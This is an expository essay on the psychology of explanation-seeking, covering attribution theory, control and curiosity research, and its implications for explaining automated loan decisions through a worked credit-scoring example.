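# The human need for understanding: why people seek explanations, and what this means for explaining automated decisions

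## What an explanation is and what it means to need one

An explanation is an answer to a question about why or how something is so. Psychologists have studied how people look for such answers since at least 1958, when Fritz Heider published *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations*, a book on how ordinary people work out the causes of one another's behaviour. Their findings are now used in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), which tries to make the outputs of automated systems understandable to people. Banks, employers and hospitals make some of their decisions with such systems. Papers in the field often start from the claim that people have a basic need to understand how decisions are made. Whether psychology supports that claim depends on what counts as an explanation and what "need" means.

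Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's automated scoring system gives her 650 points for income and savings, then subtracts 40 for a card payment she missed last spring and 30 because she changed jobs eight months ago, which leaves her with 580. The bank lends only to people with 600 points or more, so it sends her a letter of refusal, and she asks why.

### Cause, reason and justification

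Her question presupposes that the bank refused the loan. That fact is the explanandum, the thing to explain, which *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) defines as the presupposition of a why-question. A small change in wording can change the explanandum. She may want to know why the bank refused her, why her score was 580, or why a missed payment lowers a score by 40 points, and a good answer to one of these questions can be useless as an answer to another.

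Most of this research relies on an account in which a cause is an event without which the outcome would not have occurred. Both deductions pass that test. Without the missed payment she would have had 620 points, and without the change of job 610, and either score would have avoided the refusal. If she starts at 620 instead of 650, either deduction alone is enough for a refusal. Removing just one would not change the outcome, so neither seems to be the cause. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's formal definition, which Miller recommends to computer scientists, allows a cause to be a set of events. Informally, the events and the outcome must all have happened, the outcome would not have happened if the events in the set had been different, and the set must contain nothing irrelevant. In the second version of the case, the two deductions together meet these conditions.

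Many causes of an event do not explain it. The bank would not have refused her if its servers had lost power that morning, but nobody would cite the electricity supply to explain the refusal. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva make the same point in *Causal Explanation*, using the examples of oxygen as a cause of California wildfires and the big bang as a cause of today's inflation rate. For this reason, Miller distinguishes attribution, which is assigning a cause to an event, from explanation. If the bank had printed out every step of the calculation, it would have given her an attribution, and she would still have had to work out the explanation herself.

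A reason is a consideration on which an agent chose to act, and "why" can ask for either a reason or a cause. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Miller cites, separates the two questions as "how come?", which asks for a cause, and "what for?", which asks for a reason. Planets are round because of physics, not for any purpose, while ball bearings are round because designers wanted them to roll. The bank can answer the applicant's "how come?" with arithmetic, but to answer "what for?" it has to say that its managers believe borrowers who have recently missed a payment default more often, and that they want to avoid losses. Everyday and legal usage blurs this distinction. The US credit rules quoted in Broniatowski (2021), *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, require a lender to disclose the "principal reasons" for a refusal, but describe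 these as the factors the lender actually considered or scored, which are causes.

People disagree about which of the two kinds of explanation a machine should provide. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* reports an argument by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that AI systems need not explain themselves, because humans cannot explain their own neural processes. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a work of philosophy, argues from the same fact that knowledge of a system's internal computation cannot be a precondition for explaining what it does, since people have always explained and justified their decisions while knowing nothing about the wiring of their brains. This seems right, and it suggests that the applicant could get a good answer without seeing any code. But human reason explanations work because the person who gives them has beliefs and desires to report. It is far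 from clear that a program subtracting 40 points has any, and in the loan case the reasons have to come from the people who chose the rule or decided to use the system. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* also proposes keeping a human in the loop, and giving that person reason explanations.

A justification is an account of why a decision, or the rule behind it, is right, and it need not describe how the decision was made. The bank might show that missed payments predict default in its records and that the rule breaks no law, without telling the applicant which deduction led to her rejection. Even if she saw the whole calculation, she might not know whether the rule was fair. In *The imperative of interpretable machines* (2020), Stoyanovich, Van Bavel and West use credit scoring as one of their examples and separate an account of the outcome, an account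 of the rules that produced the score, and an answer to the question "why are the rules what they are?" They add that when a system learns its rules from data, the choice of data needs justifying too, so if the 40-point deduction was learned from past loans, the bank would also have to justify its choice of those loans.

### Understanding and the sense of understanding

Suppose the bank writes back, "Your application did not meet our lending criteria, which reflect your overall credit profile." The applicant may well be satisfied and have a sense of understanding, the feeling that she understands. Whether she actually understands depends on what she can now recall, predict or do. From this letter alone, she couldn't name the two deductions. She couldn't say whether her brother, who has the same income and has never missed a payment, would get the loan, and she wouldn't know what to change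 before applying again.

The feeling and the ability often go together, so it is easy to miss cases where people have one without the other. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023), in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, warn that a simplified account of an AI system can give people a sense of understanding without any actual learning. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* cites a similar finding that explanations can make people who use a machine's advice more confident in its output without making their own judgments more accurate. The distinction matters for any claim about needs because the bank would have to write a different letter to meet a need for the feeling than to meet a need for the ability.

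### Four senses of "need"

In the weakest sense, to need an explanation is to want one for the moment. The applicant reads the letter and wonders what went wrong, but has forgotten about it by the weekend. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) uses "need" in roughly this sense. On its account, the need arises when someone's behaviour does not fit one's model of that person, so an applicant who knew her record was poor might never ask. Even good behaviour can call for explanation, as when a toddler plays an optimal chess move. The need shrinks over time and varies with how far one trusts the other party. In *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) propose that people also weigh up whether an explanation is worth having, by asking whether it will help them act, feel better or understand more.

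"Need" can also mean a drive like thirst, which is unpleasant until it is satisfied. The nearest thing in the psychology that XAI papers cite is the need for cognitive closure, the desire for any definite answer over confusion and ambiguity. Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, define it as a "desire for definite knowledge on some issue" and treat it partly as a state that situations bring on. Kruglanski's summary of the research, *The Need for Closure*, lists time pressure, fatigue, background noise and alcohol among the conditions that may close people's minds. Any firm answer can satisfy the need for closure, even a wrong one, whereas only drink satisfies thirst.

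In a third sense, a need is a stable trait that varies between people, as sociability does. Kruglanski and Webster also use "need for cognitive closure" in this sense. A participant in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of what people want from AI decisions, in effect described such a trait when they wanted explanations as "a person that's very analytical". The same participant also said that people need an explanation in order to appeal, which is a different kind of need because it serves a purpose and ends when the appeal does. Other participants thought an explanation might be unnecessary if the reason was obvious, already known or too hard to follow. If the need is a trait, some refused applicants will have a strong need for an explanation and others very little, so we can't conclude anything about people in general.

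Last, a need can be a requirement for well-being, as vitamin C is. Sailors who lacked it fell ill with scurvy even though they did not crave it. The evidence for this kind of need is what happens to people who go without, whatever they say they want. Psychologists who study basic needs therefore require much more evidence than that people like something or ask for it. This is the strongest of the four meanings and the one that words like "basic" and "fundamental" suggest.

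### Where the claim of a basic need comes from

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) states the claim most plainly: "Decades of research document explanation as a fundamental human need." It cites five works in support, none by Kruglanski: about 45 pages of Heider's book, Bertram Malle's *How the Mind Explains Behavior*, Tania Lombrozo's article "The instrumental value of explanations", Frank Keil's review "Explanation and understanding", and a conference paper by Maartje de Graaf and Malle on how people explain action.

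These authors mostly account for why people seek explanations by describing what explanations are for. In Miller's summary, Heider held that people want a stable model of someone or something so that they can predict and control it, Malle that they want to find meaning and manage their dealings with others, and Lombrozo that explanations help people learn. But people don't need everything that is useful to them, just as a traveller who knows the road can do without a map. To justify calling the need "fundamental", the five works would have to show that people who get no explanation fare worse than people who do, that this holds across many kinds of people and situations, and that it holds even where the explanation would have given them no practical advantage. To apply the claim to automated decisions, they would also have to show that the need extends to the process behind a decision, since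 Heider's subject was the behaviour of other people.

Nussberger and colleagues' own studies fit a more modest reading. They asked 170 Americans how important it was that an AI system be explainable, even if it performed accurately, in each of twenty applications. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median answer was 5 for reviewing parole cases, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings averaged about 3.7 in representative samples from the United States and Britain. In a further experiment, higher stakes and scarcer resources (the paper counts loans as scarce) each raised the ratings. When participants had to trade explainability against accuracy, they favoured accuracy, most of all where stakes were high and resources scarce. This preference does not refute a basic need, since people often trade one need against another. The gap between parole cases and pictures is harder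 to reconcile with a standing need to understand decisions as such. As Nussberger and colleagues note, all of these results measure attitudes. They do not show how people fare without explanations.

*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) draws on Kruglanski's line of psychology to claim that humans have an "intrinsic, metabolically driven motivation to eliminate ambiguity" and to secure a definitive answer. The passage cites one source for the term "need for cognitive closure" and none for the claim that the motivation is intrinsic and metabolic. To support that claim, research on closure would have to show that everyone has this motive and that it has a basis in the body's use of energy. Evidence that the need differs between people, and rises and falls with noise and fatigue, is some way short of that. Wanting an answer is also different from wanting to understand, since the empty letter about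 her "overall credit profile" might give the applicant all the closure she wants. The paper itself uses the motive to argue against the usual kind of explanation, on the grounds that a coherent rationale satisfies people too early and they stop checking whether the machine is right.

Other texts cite fewer sources. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review of the field, calls it "part of human nature to assign causal attribution of events" and cites one source for this. Even if that is true, people who readily assign causes may not need to be told them. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) presents it as a "basic intuition", without citation, that the decision-maker, the decision subject (the person about whom a decision is made) or both need to understand why and how a decision came about.

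Official texts tend to argue on other grounds. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, and the Alan Turing Institute, opens with accountability and law. It says that people should be able to hold someone to account for a decision, and that a decision without any explanation may limit their autonomy. Broniatowski, writing for the US standards agency NIST, draws on psychology, but to argue that people differ in how much detail they want and that explanations of how a system works mainly suit technical staff. Stoyanovich and colleagues, who cite neither Heider nor Kruglanski, call interpretability an imperative and base much of their case on procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how a decision was made.

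Texts about explaining automated decisions often use "need" in an ethical sense. According to *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, a survey by Luciano Floridi and colleagues found that every AI ethics document they examined referred to a need to understand AI's decision-making and hold it to account. This kind of need is a demand on whoever runs the system. A bank could owe an applicant an explanation even if she didn't want one, so the ethical argument doesn't depend on psychological evidence and can't replace it.

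### Five views of why people seek explanations

Psychology offers at least five accounts of what the applicant is after when she asks why:

- **Prediction and control:** people look for the causes of events, and of behaviour above all, so that they can foresee what will happen next and influence it.
- **Learning:** people explain because explaining builds general knowledge that they can carry over to new cases.
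- **Ending uncertainty:** people find an open question uncomfortable and want a definite answer that closes it.
- **Answering a question:** an explanation is one person's reply to another, and it succeeds when it supplies what the asker did not know.
- **Fair treatment:** people want reasons because reasons let them judge whether those in charge dealt with them properly.

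## The view that people explain in order to predict and control

Someone who sees that a friend is upset usually wants to know why. Knowing would help them comfort the friend, perhaps fix the problem, and avoid the same trouble next time. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Inferring Cause and Effect in the Social World* uses this example to introduce attribution theory, the group of theories that grew out of Heider's work. Most of them share the idea that people look for causes because knowing the cause of an event lets them foresee it and may let them change it. On this view, the refused applicant asks why so that she can decide whether to apply again, try another bank or change something first.

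### Moving shapes and stable causes

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 women students a film about two and a half minutes long. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. The researchers asked the students only to write down what happened. One student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. The other 33 described living beings, mostly people, but in two cases birds. In a typical story, two men fight over a woman, she hides in a room, the loser helps her escape, and the winner smashes the walls in a rage. The researchers told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people. Of these, 35 called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 33 thought the disc went into the house for protection.

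Heider and Simmel then tried to work out what in the film produced these interpretations. When the large triangle runs up to the small one and stops, and the small one moves off in the same direction, viewers see the large one hit the small one. If the film runs backwards, the small triangle seems to hit the large one, because the shape that moves first looks like the cause. The door moves only while a shape is touching it, so the movement alone doesn't show which is moving the other. Yet all the viewers saw the shapes push or pull the door, whichever way the film ran. Heider and Simmel's explanation is that viewers drew on the rest of the film, where the shapes move by themselves and the door never does.

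Heider and Simmel argue that seeing things this way helps people adapt to their surroundings. Someone who sees only movements has a string of unconnected changes. Once she attributes them to a bully who wants to catch the disc, the changes follow from something that stays the same. They compare this to looking out of a moving train, where the shifting views make sense only in relation to distant objects that stay put. Their experiment did not test whether attribution helps in this way, because they did not ask the viewers to predict what the shapes would do next.

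The film is also less neutral than it looks. Malle and Ickes (2000), in *Fritz Heider*, quote his later recollection that he had planned the small triangle and the disc as lovers or friends and the large triangle as a bully, and they conclude that viewers were picking up a story he had put there. Many later researchers used the same film, and the 32 new films in *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* also depict planned social plots. The reversed version, which Heider and Simmel showed to a third group of 44, is the closest to an unplanned film. All but two viewers still saw human actions, as instructed, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner, and in another it was a father arguing with his wife about their child.

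In his 1958 book, Heider turned the point about stable causes into a general account. He called the causes behind events, and above all other people's motives, "the invariances of the environment". Malle and Ickes stress that an invariance need not be a lasting trait. A desire that lasts an afternoon counts, because it stays fixed while the behaviour around it changes. Heider's best illustration compares a falling stone with an attacker. A climber who sees a stone falling towards him can step behind a ledge, and the stone will not change course. If another person wants to hit him with the stone, that person will walk round the ledge. To predict the falling stone, the climber needs to know its path, but to predict the attacker he needs to know the goal, because the attacker's path will change whenever the climber moves. This is probably the best argument for the view, as it shows that knowing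 a motive can support predictions where a record of past movements would fail.

Heider broke actions into parts for the same purpose. Whether a man rows across a lake depends on whether he can and whether he tries. Whether he can depends on his ability relative to the difficulty of the crossing. Trying consists of intention (what he is trying to do) and effort (how hard he tries). Heider treated ability and trying as multiplied together, so if either is zero, the man contributes nothing. The environment adds to the result or takes away from it, and a good wind can carry the boat across without any rowing. Each part supports a different prediction. If the man got across because the lake was calm, he may fail tomorrow, but if it was because he is an excellent rower, he will probably manage even in a breeze.

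Heider's point about motives is hard to apply to a scoring program, which may have none.

### What one act reveals about a person

In 1965 Edward Jones and Keith Davis developed part of Heider's account into a theory of correspondent inference. It describes how an observer infers an intention from an act, and then a lasting trait from the intention. An inference is correspondent when the same word fits both the act and the trait, as when an observer hears a hostile remark and concludes that the speaker is a hostile person. According to Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory*, the observer must first believe that the person was able to perform the act and knew its likely consequences. The observer then compares what the person chose with what they rejected, and looks for effects that only the chosen option has.

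Suppose a loan officer has money for one more loan and two applicants with the same income and the same clean record. One is thirty and the other is sixty, and the officer picks the younger. An observer would naturally conclude that he prefers younger borrowers. If the younger applicant had also earned more and asked for less, the observer could infer little about the officer's view of age, since any of the three differences could have decided the choice. Observers also learn more from unexpected acts. Most officers would refuse someone who never repays, so an observer learns almost nothing about an officer from that refusal, but learns a good deal if the officer refuses someone with a spotless record.

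People do not follow this scheme very well. In 1967 Jones and Victor Harris asked students to read an essay for or against Fidel Castro and estimate the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (against) to 70 (in favour). Some students were told that the writer had no choice of side. They should have learned almost nothing about the writer's attitude from the essay, but they still rated writers of pro-Castro essays at about 44 and writers of anti-Castro essays at about 23. An applicant could make the same mistake by thinking that the clerk who signed her refusal letter is hard-hearted, when the clerk only passed on a score. If people attribute traits in order to predict behaviour, this habit will often lead them to predict badly.

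### Kelley's covariation model

Jones and Davis dealt mainly with single acts, while Harold Kelley's model, which he published in 1967 and developed further in 1973, deals with repeated observation. In his model, people observe an effect over time and attribute it to the possible cause that is present when the effect occurs and absent when it does not. Heider and Simmel's viewers did something like this with the door.

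Suppose a human officer, not a program, refuses the applicant. The cause might lie in the officer, in the applicant or in the circumstances of that day. Kelley named three kinds of information that help people decide among these causes. Consensus is whether other people act the same way, in this case whether other officers would refuse her too. Distinctiveness is whether the officer refuses only her or nearly everyone. Consistency is whether he refuses her each time she applies.

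| Consensus | Distinctiveness | Consistency | Likely attribution | What she could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: other officers would lend to her | Low: he refuses most people | High: he refuses her every time | The officer | Ask for another officer |
| High: other officers refuse her too | High: he lends to most people | High: he refuses her every time | The applicant | Improve her record |
| Low: other officers would lend to her | High: he lends to most people | Low: he has approved her before | The circumstances | Come back another day |

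In the top row, she applies to the officer three times in a year and he refuses her each time. Because he refuses her on different days, the circumstances of any one day are not the cause. He has also refused eighteen of his last twenty applicants, so refusals happen whether or not she is the one applying. Four of his colleagues look at her file, and all four would lend to her. Because the refusal disappears when the officer changes, she attributes it to him.

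Other patterns point to a combination of causes. If the loan officer lends to most people but refuses this applicant every time, and his colleagues would lend to her, the cause is something about the two of them together. Perhaps they once quarrelled.

The last column of the table shows what the applicant would have to change, under each attribution, to get a different result. This is why the model fits the idea of prediction and control so well. An applicant who wrongly blames the officer will waste time trying other officers, and one who wrongly blames herself may spend a year repairing a record that other officers would accept.

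A person refused once by an automated system usually has none of the three kinds of information. She has applied only once, so she doesn't know whether the same application would fail next month. She can't see what happened to other applicants, so she doesn't know whether the system turns down most people or hardly anyone. She also has no second opinion. If every branch of the bank runs the same program, she learns no more from ten branches' refusals than from one. She would have to apply to other lenders to learn anything about consensus.

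Someone refused once by a bank officer may not know much more than someone refused by an automated system. But she can ask one of the officer's colleagues to look at the file, and she has spent her life learning how people behave. A bank that uses an automated system could provide some of the missing information. It could publish the share of applicants it refuses, and it could tell applicants that its rule is fixed, so the same details will always get the same score. Applicants would then know that they were not refused because someone was having a bad day.

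### Explaining a single refusal

Kelley recognised that people often have to explain something they have seen only once. He argued that they then rely on causal schemas, which are assumptions about how the causes of a certain kind of event usually combine. One such assumption is that any of several causes would have been enough to produce the event. People who assume this give less weight to one possible cause when another plausible cause is present, which Kelley called the discounting principle. For example, if an athlete fails a drug test, people become less sure that she cheated when they learn that a rival had tampered with her drinks.

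Discounting can mislead the loan applicant. She remembers the missed payment, accepts it as a good enough explanation, and stops wondering about her change of job. In fact, it took both deductions to bring her below the bank's limit. Even if either had been enough on its own, as discounting assumes, the bank would still have refused her because of the job if the missed payment were cleared from her record. A person can therefore find a sufficient cause of an outcome without learning how to change it.

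Bernard Weiner studied how people are affected by the causes they assign to events, mostly their own successes and failures. He sorted causes by three dimensions. Locus is whether the cause lies inside or outside the person, stability is whether it will last, and controllability is whether anyone can do something about it. A student who fails an exam might blame low ability, which is internal, stable and hard to control, or lack of effort, which is also internal but can change by the next exam. In Weiner's theory, stability affects what people expect to happen next, locus affects how they feel about the result, and controllability affects whether they keep trying.

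The applicant's missed payment is an internal cause, and she can avoid missing another, whereas the rule that deducts 40 points is external and out of her control. Her short time in the job is a problem that will pass if she stays. But if she gets only a vague letter, she may conclude that banks do not lend to people like her, which is a stable cause she cannot control, and never apply again. Weiner's work gives the bank a practical reason to name the causes she can change. We learn less from it about why people look for causes, because it starts from the attributions they have already made.

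### How well the theory describes people

Leslie McArthur tested Kelley's model in 1972. She gave people short statements such as "John laughs at the comedian", with information about consensus, distinctiveness and consistency, and asked them what had probably caused the event. Consistency accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in attributions, distinctiveness for about 10 per cent and consensus for only about 3 per cent. Later researchers disputed how generally people neglect consensus. Because McArthur gave participants information already sorted into Kelley's categories, her results show that people can use it, but not whether they would look for it themselves.

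Another prediction did much worse. In 1971 Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people explain their own behaviour by the situation and other people's behaviour by their traits. A man says he shouted because the children were fighting, and his neighbour says it was because he has a temper. The idea follows quite naturally from Kelley's model, because people know how they have acted on other occasions and so have information about the distinctiveness and consistency of their own behaviour that observers lack. For decades textbooks treated this actor-observer asymmetry as well established.

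In 2006 Bertram Malle pooled 173 published studies of the actor-observer asymmetry, the proposed tendency to explain one's own behavior by the situation and other people's by their character. Its average size was between −0.016 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on how he calculated it. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. After he corrected for journals' likely preference for positive results, the average was about zero. The predicted pattern did appear for negative events, but it was reversed for positive ones. People tended to blame the situation for their failures and credit themselves for their successes, which looks more like protecting their self-image than working out what will happen next. An applicant who calls the bank's rules absurd may also be protecting their self-image.

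This is a weaker objection to Heider than it may seem. Malle and Ickes argue that later researchers misread him by centring his theory on the contrast between person and situation, when he cared most about the distinction between intentional and unintentional behaviour. In Kelley's model, "the officer" is the right attribution whether he refused out of spite or because he misread the form, yet the applicant would need to respond quite differently in the two cases. Reisenzein and Rudolph, in *The Discovery of Common-Sense Psychology*, agree that Jones, Kelley and Weiner read Heider selectively, but they also blame a lack of contact between disciplines, since philosophers had been analysing explanations by beliefs and desires from the 1960s. Malle later built a theory of reason explanations on this neglected part of Heider's work. The argument about the stone, the best case for prediction,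 therefore concerns motives, which most attribution research left out.

Nussberger and colleagues, writing about automated decisions, cite Heider's book as evidence of a fundamental need for explanation. The book cannot document such a need as an experiment would because, as Reisenzein and Rudolph point out, it is not an empirical work. Heider analysed the everyday words people use for behaviour, such as "can", "try" and "want", and drew on fables, novels and plays. This material can show how people think about causes, but not that they suffer when they lack explanations.

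### Whether losing control makes people look for causes

None of these studies tests the motive itself. If people look for causes in order to have control, then people who have just lost control should look harder. Thane and Nancy Pittman tested this in 1980. To take away some participants' sense of control, they gave them problems to solve with feedback unrelated to their answers. All the participants then read an essay and judged why its author had written it. Some were told that the author had been paid, and others that the essay came from a private journal. This information affected the judgments of participants who had lost control more than those of the others, as one would expect if losing control makes people pay closer attention to causes.

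Whitson and Galinsky (2008), in *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception*, proposed that people who lack control will see patterns that are not there. In one of their six experiments, participants looked at twelve grainy pictures with no image in them. Those who had received random feedback reported seeing an image in 5.2 of the pictures on average, compared with 3.5 for those who had not. In another experiment, participants wrote about a threatening event in which they either had or lacked control. Those who wrote about lacking control saw more images in random dots and more conspiracies in ambiguous stories.

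In a third experiment, participants read 24 statements about two companies. Both companies had twice as much good news as bad, but there were fewer statements about company B. Participants who had first read that the stock market was volatile remembered more bad news about B than there had been, and 25 per cent of them chose to invest in it, compared with 58 per cent of those who had read that the market was stable.

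The statistical evidence is weaker than this list suggests. The experiments had between about 25 and 50 participants each. Whitson and Galinsky acknowledge that these samples are not large, but argue that only large effects could have reached significance with so few people, and that the results are all in the same direction. But almost all of their main comparisons have p-values between 0.02 and the usual limit of 0.05, and the one for the grainy pictures was above it, at 0.09. A large effect should have produced some much smaller p-values, and a modest one should have gone undetected in several experiments of this size.

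Larger efforts to repeat the finding have mostly failed. Van Elk and Lodder, in *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (2018), ran seven experiments on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs and the tendency to detect living agents. A loss of control had no effect on any of them, and a Bayesian analysis showed that the data fit no effect better than an effect. They also re-examined an earlier meta-analysis and found strong signs that journals had published only the positive results. They suspect that writing about a past loss of control may not make people feel less in control.

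If that suspicion were right, the experiments could not test the motive, because nobody in them would have felt a loss of control. In *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020) checked whether the writing task lowered people's sense of control. In their first study, 272 people wrote about an event they could not control, an event they could control or last night's dinner. People who recalled a loss of control did feel less in control of their lives, rating their control at 2.64 on a scale from 1 to 4, against 2.96 for people who wrote about dinner. Yet they did not believe in conspiracies more. Their belief was slightly lower, at 3.66 against 3.99 on a scale from 1 to 7, but the difference was not statistically significant.

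Answering questions about control might also have given people back some of their sense of control, so Stojanov and colleagues dropped those questions from their third study. They still found no effect. Across all six studies, lowering people's sense of control did not change their belief in conspiracies. *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?* cites a meta-analysis that did find a small effect on belief in particular conspiracies, but none on conspiracy thinking in general.

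People who generally feel less in control believe more in conspiracies. The correlation in Stojanov and colleagues' first study was −0.24. But a person who comes to believe that a secret group runs the world might well feel less in control as a result, so the correlation doesn't show which comes first.

These failures count against the claim that people invent patterns to make up for lost control, but less so against the view that people look for real causes in order to predict and control events. Whitson and Galinsky could not test whether losing control makes people better at finding real patterns, because nearly everyone in their experiment spotted the images that were really there. The Pittmans' study comes closer to testing the view, since its participants had true and relevant information to use, but it is a single experiment on judgments about an essay.

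One of Whitson and Galinsky's results, if it holds up, also fits the view badly. In their last experiment, people who had recalled a loss of control saw images in 5.4 of the empty pictures, but only in 3.2 if they had first filled in a questionnaire about a value that mattered to them. Thinking about one's values gives no control over anything, so if it removes the urge to find patterns, the urge came from an unpleasant feeling, and anything else that relieves the feeling will remove the urge too.

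Older studies that Whitson and Galinsky mention in their introduction give better evidence that control matters to well-being. People who can decide how long a painful shock lasts, or only believe they can, show less bodily arousal. Learning the details of a painful medical procedure can make patients less anxious and help them recover sooner. This evidence is closer to the strongest sense of "need" because it concerns how people fare, not what they say they want. But the details of a procedure mainly tell patients what will happen rather than why. The bank could do something similar for the applicant by telling her when she may apply again and what score she will need, without explaining why a missed payment lowers a score by 40 points.

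## The view that people explain in order to learn

On the learning view, people seek explanations because explaining builds general knowledge that they can use in new cases. The view overlaps with Heider's, since knowledge of causes also helps people predict, but it implies that a chance to learn can be enough to make someone ask why, even when they have nothing particular to predict or control. For example, people ask why ice cubes crackle in a drink, although few of them hope to do anything about it. Similarly, if a second bank lends the applicant the money, she no longer has to decide where to apply or what to change, but she may still wonder why the first bank refused her.

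### The pleasure of finding an explanation

In 1998 the psychologist Alison Gopnik compared explanation to orgasm. People have sex largely for pleasure, and the pleasure exists because it leads them to reproduce. Gopnik argued that the pleasure of finding an explanation likewise exists because it leads people to build theories about what causes what.

Gopnik argues that humans have a mental system for forming causal theories. It is easiest to see in children and scientists, but it also operates in everyday life. Discovering causes often takes effort because people have to intervene in the world, as scientists do when they run experiments and children do when they play. Gopnik therefore supposes that the system comes with a "theory drive", which pushes people to interpret new evidence with their existing theories and to revise those theories in response. In her account, explanation is what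 people feel when they satisfy this drive. *Explanations as orgasms*, a commentary on her argument, describes a feeling of "hmm" that starts the search and a feeling of "aha" that accompanies the answer. It agrees that researchers have neglected these feelings, but questions Gopnik's picture of children as little scientists.

Gopnik accepts that the feeling of understanding does not guarantee learning. Just as people can have sex without conceiving a child, they can presumably have the "aha" without learning anything true. The applicant might have it when she reads the letter about her "overall credit profile". If Gopnik is right, people directly want the sense of understanding, and they gain actual understanding only to the extent that pursuing that sense tends to produce it.

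It is hard to test a claim about what a feeling is for, but research on curiosity has produced several claims about when people will have the feeling, and these are easier to test.

### Curiosity as a gap in knowledge

The economist George Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, described curiosity as a kind of deprivation that people feel when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. He meant this to explain some odd features of curiosity, such as how intense it is, how quickly it passes, and how often the answer disappoints.

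People judge what they know against what they want to know, much as they might judge their income against a neighbour's. Before she was refused credit, the applicant knew nothing about credit scoring and did not mind. She knows no less now, but the refusal letter has drawn her attention to something she doesn't know.

This means that learning a little can make people more curious. *The Psychology of Curiosity*, Boris Smus's summary of Loewenstein's paper, describes some of the evidence. In one study, people could uncover the squares of a grid one at a time. They uncovered more squares when each hid part of a single animal than when each hid a different animal, presumably because every new piece made them notice what was missing. In another, people who had guessed which US states lie at the country's extremes and received immediate feedback were more curious than people who had not guessed.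 Similarly, a bank that mentions only the missed payment may make the applicant more curious than she was before.

Gopnik stresses the pleasure of finding out, while Loewenstein stresses the discomfort of not knowing. Noordewier (2020) treats these as two motives that operate together, so curiosity feels better or worse depending on which is stronger.

### Measuring what there is to learn

Loewenstein proposed measuring the gap in bits, the unit of information theory. The usual measure of uncertainty in that theory is entropy. If a person gives each possible explanation *i* a probability *pᵢ*, their uncertainty is

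H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose the applicant can think of four explanations for the refusal and finds them equally likely: her savings were too low, the missed payment was enough by itself, the change of job was enough by itself, or the missed payment and the change of job together brought her below the limit. Each has a probability of 1/4 and adds 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 to the sum, so her uncertainty is 2 bits. An answer removes some or all of this uncertainty by ruling out explanations.

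| What the bank tells her | Explanations still open | Uncertainty left | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| She did not meet the lending criteria | All four | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Her change of job counted against her | Job alone, or job and payment together | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Both deductions together caused the refusal | One | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Before she asks a question, she can work out how much she can expect to learn from it. This expected information gain is her present entropy minus the average entropy she expects to have left, with each possible answer weighted by its probability. If she asks whether her savings were the problem, she has a 1/4 chance of hearing yes and being certain, and a 3/4 chance of hearing no, which leaves three explanations and about 1.58 bits of entropy. The average left over is 1.19 bits, so the expected gain is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits. Asking whether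 her change of job counted is slightly better, because either answer leaves two explanations and she is sure to gain 1 bit.

These figures depend on what she believes. If she is 97 per cent sure that the missed payment alone was to blame and gives the other three explanations 1 per cent each, her uncertainty is only about 0.24 bits. She then expects to learn almost nothing by asking, even if she is wrong and the true answer would correct her.

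Entropy also doesn't measure whether the answer matters. If she thinks the clerk who signed her letter is equally likely to have been born in any of four towns, she has 2 bits of uncertainty about that too, but she probably won't ask. A theory of curiosity based on learning has to specify what people care about learning.

### What makes people ask why

In *A functional approach to explanation-seeking curiosity* (2020), Emily Liquin and Tania Lombrozo investigated why people wonder about some facts and ignore most others. People are unlikely to ask why a tree is 57 feet tall, though they might if all the trees around it were 56. Liquin and Lombrozo use "explanation-seeking curiosity" to mean the state that moves a person to find out why or how something is so. They reasoned that if this state exists to help people learn, it should be strongest when people expect to learn something worthwhile.

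They tested 13 candidate triggers, which participants rated for each question.

| Group | What participants judged |
|---|---|
| Learning about the fact itself | How much the answer would teach them; whether there was anything to learn from it, even for someone who knew it already |
| Learning that carries over to other cases | Whether the answer would reveal a real pattern; how useful it would be to them; how broadly it would apply; how simple it was likely to be |
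| Learning from experts | Whether answering took special expertise; how complex the answer was likely to be (the same rating as simplicity, reversed) |
| Fit with what they already knew | How surprising the fact was; how new it was to them; how sure they were of the answer; whether the fact fitted their beliefs; how easily they could imagine it being otherwise |
| Tone | Whether the fact was good or bad |

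In the first study, 195 Americans each read eight "why" questions, such as why most pencils are yellow, from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. They rated their curiosity about each question, along with the 13 triggers, and then chose three to see answered. The odds of choosing a question rose by 69 per cent for each standard deviation increase in rated curiosity.

The best predictors of curiosity were the two ratings of learning about the fact and the rating of future usefulness. Surprise and the information gap also predicted curiosity independently, but less strongly. The ratings of fit with existing knowledge together accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in curiosity. When Liquin and Lombrozo added the ratings of what people expected from the answer, the figure rose to 51 per cent.

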